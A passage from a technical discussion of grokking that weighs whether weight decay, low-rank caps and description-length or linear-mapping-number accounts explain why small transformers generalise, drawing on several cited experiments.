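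Xu describes removing weight decay as reversing compression, meaning that a linear formula can then recover the number of open brackets from a hidden layer more accurately. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation with weight decay and 99% without it. A small neural network could recover 99% in both cases, so the layer contained the information either way. Xu didn't measure description length, and a representation that a linear formula can decode is arguably simpler. The experiment therefore shows that generalisation doesn't depend on continued weight decay, but not that the solution became more complicated without it.

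*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that a network's core, a set of directions both necessary and sufficient for its answers, can even grow under weight decay. In transformers that had grokked addition mod 53, the core kept gaining dimensions while weight decay continued, but stayed compact when weight decay was switched off. So after grokking, weight decay can shrink the norm while spreading the solution over more directions.

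### From rank to description length

None of these experiments manipulated the linear-mapping number or the compressed file size, so they test those accounts only indirectly. They are more relevant to file size, because the compression procedure DeMoss and colleagues used also truncates singular values. At rank 16, the matrix feeding the hidden neurons can be stored as 10,240 numbers instead of 65,536. But this removes only 28% of the 196,608 numbers in the transformer's main matrices, and the network can still store memorised answers in the other matrices. Capping the rank of one matrix therefore doesn't force the whole network to have a short description.

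Rank is even less closely connected to the LMN. A purely linear network has an LMN of 1 even if its matrices have full rank, while Telgarsky's repeated tent function needs only three neurons per copy but can have a very high LMN. The rank caps are evidence against the claim that low rank in a single matrix drives grokking, but they don't test whether a shorter description of the whole network, or a function with fewer linear maps, would make the network generalise sooner.
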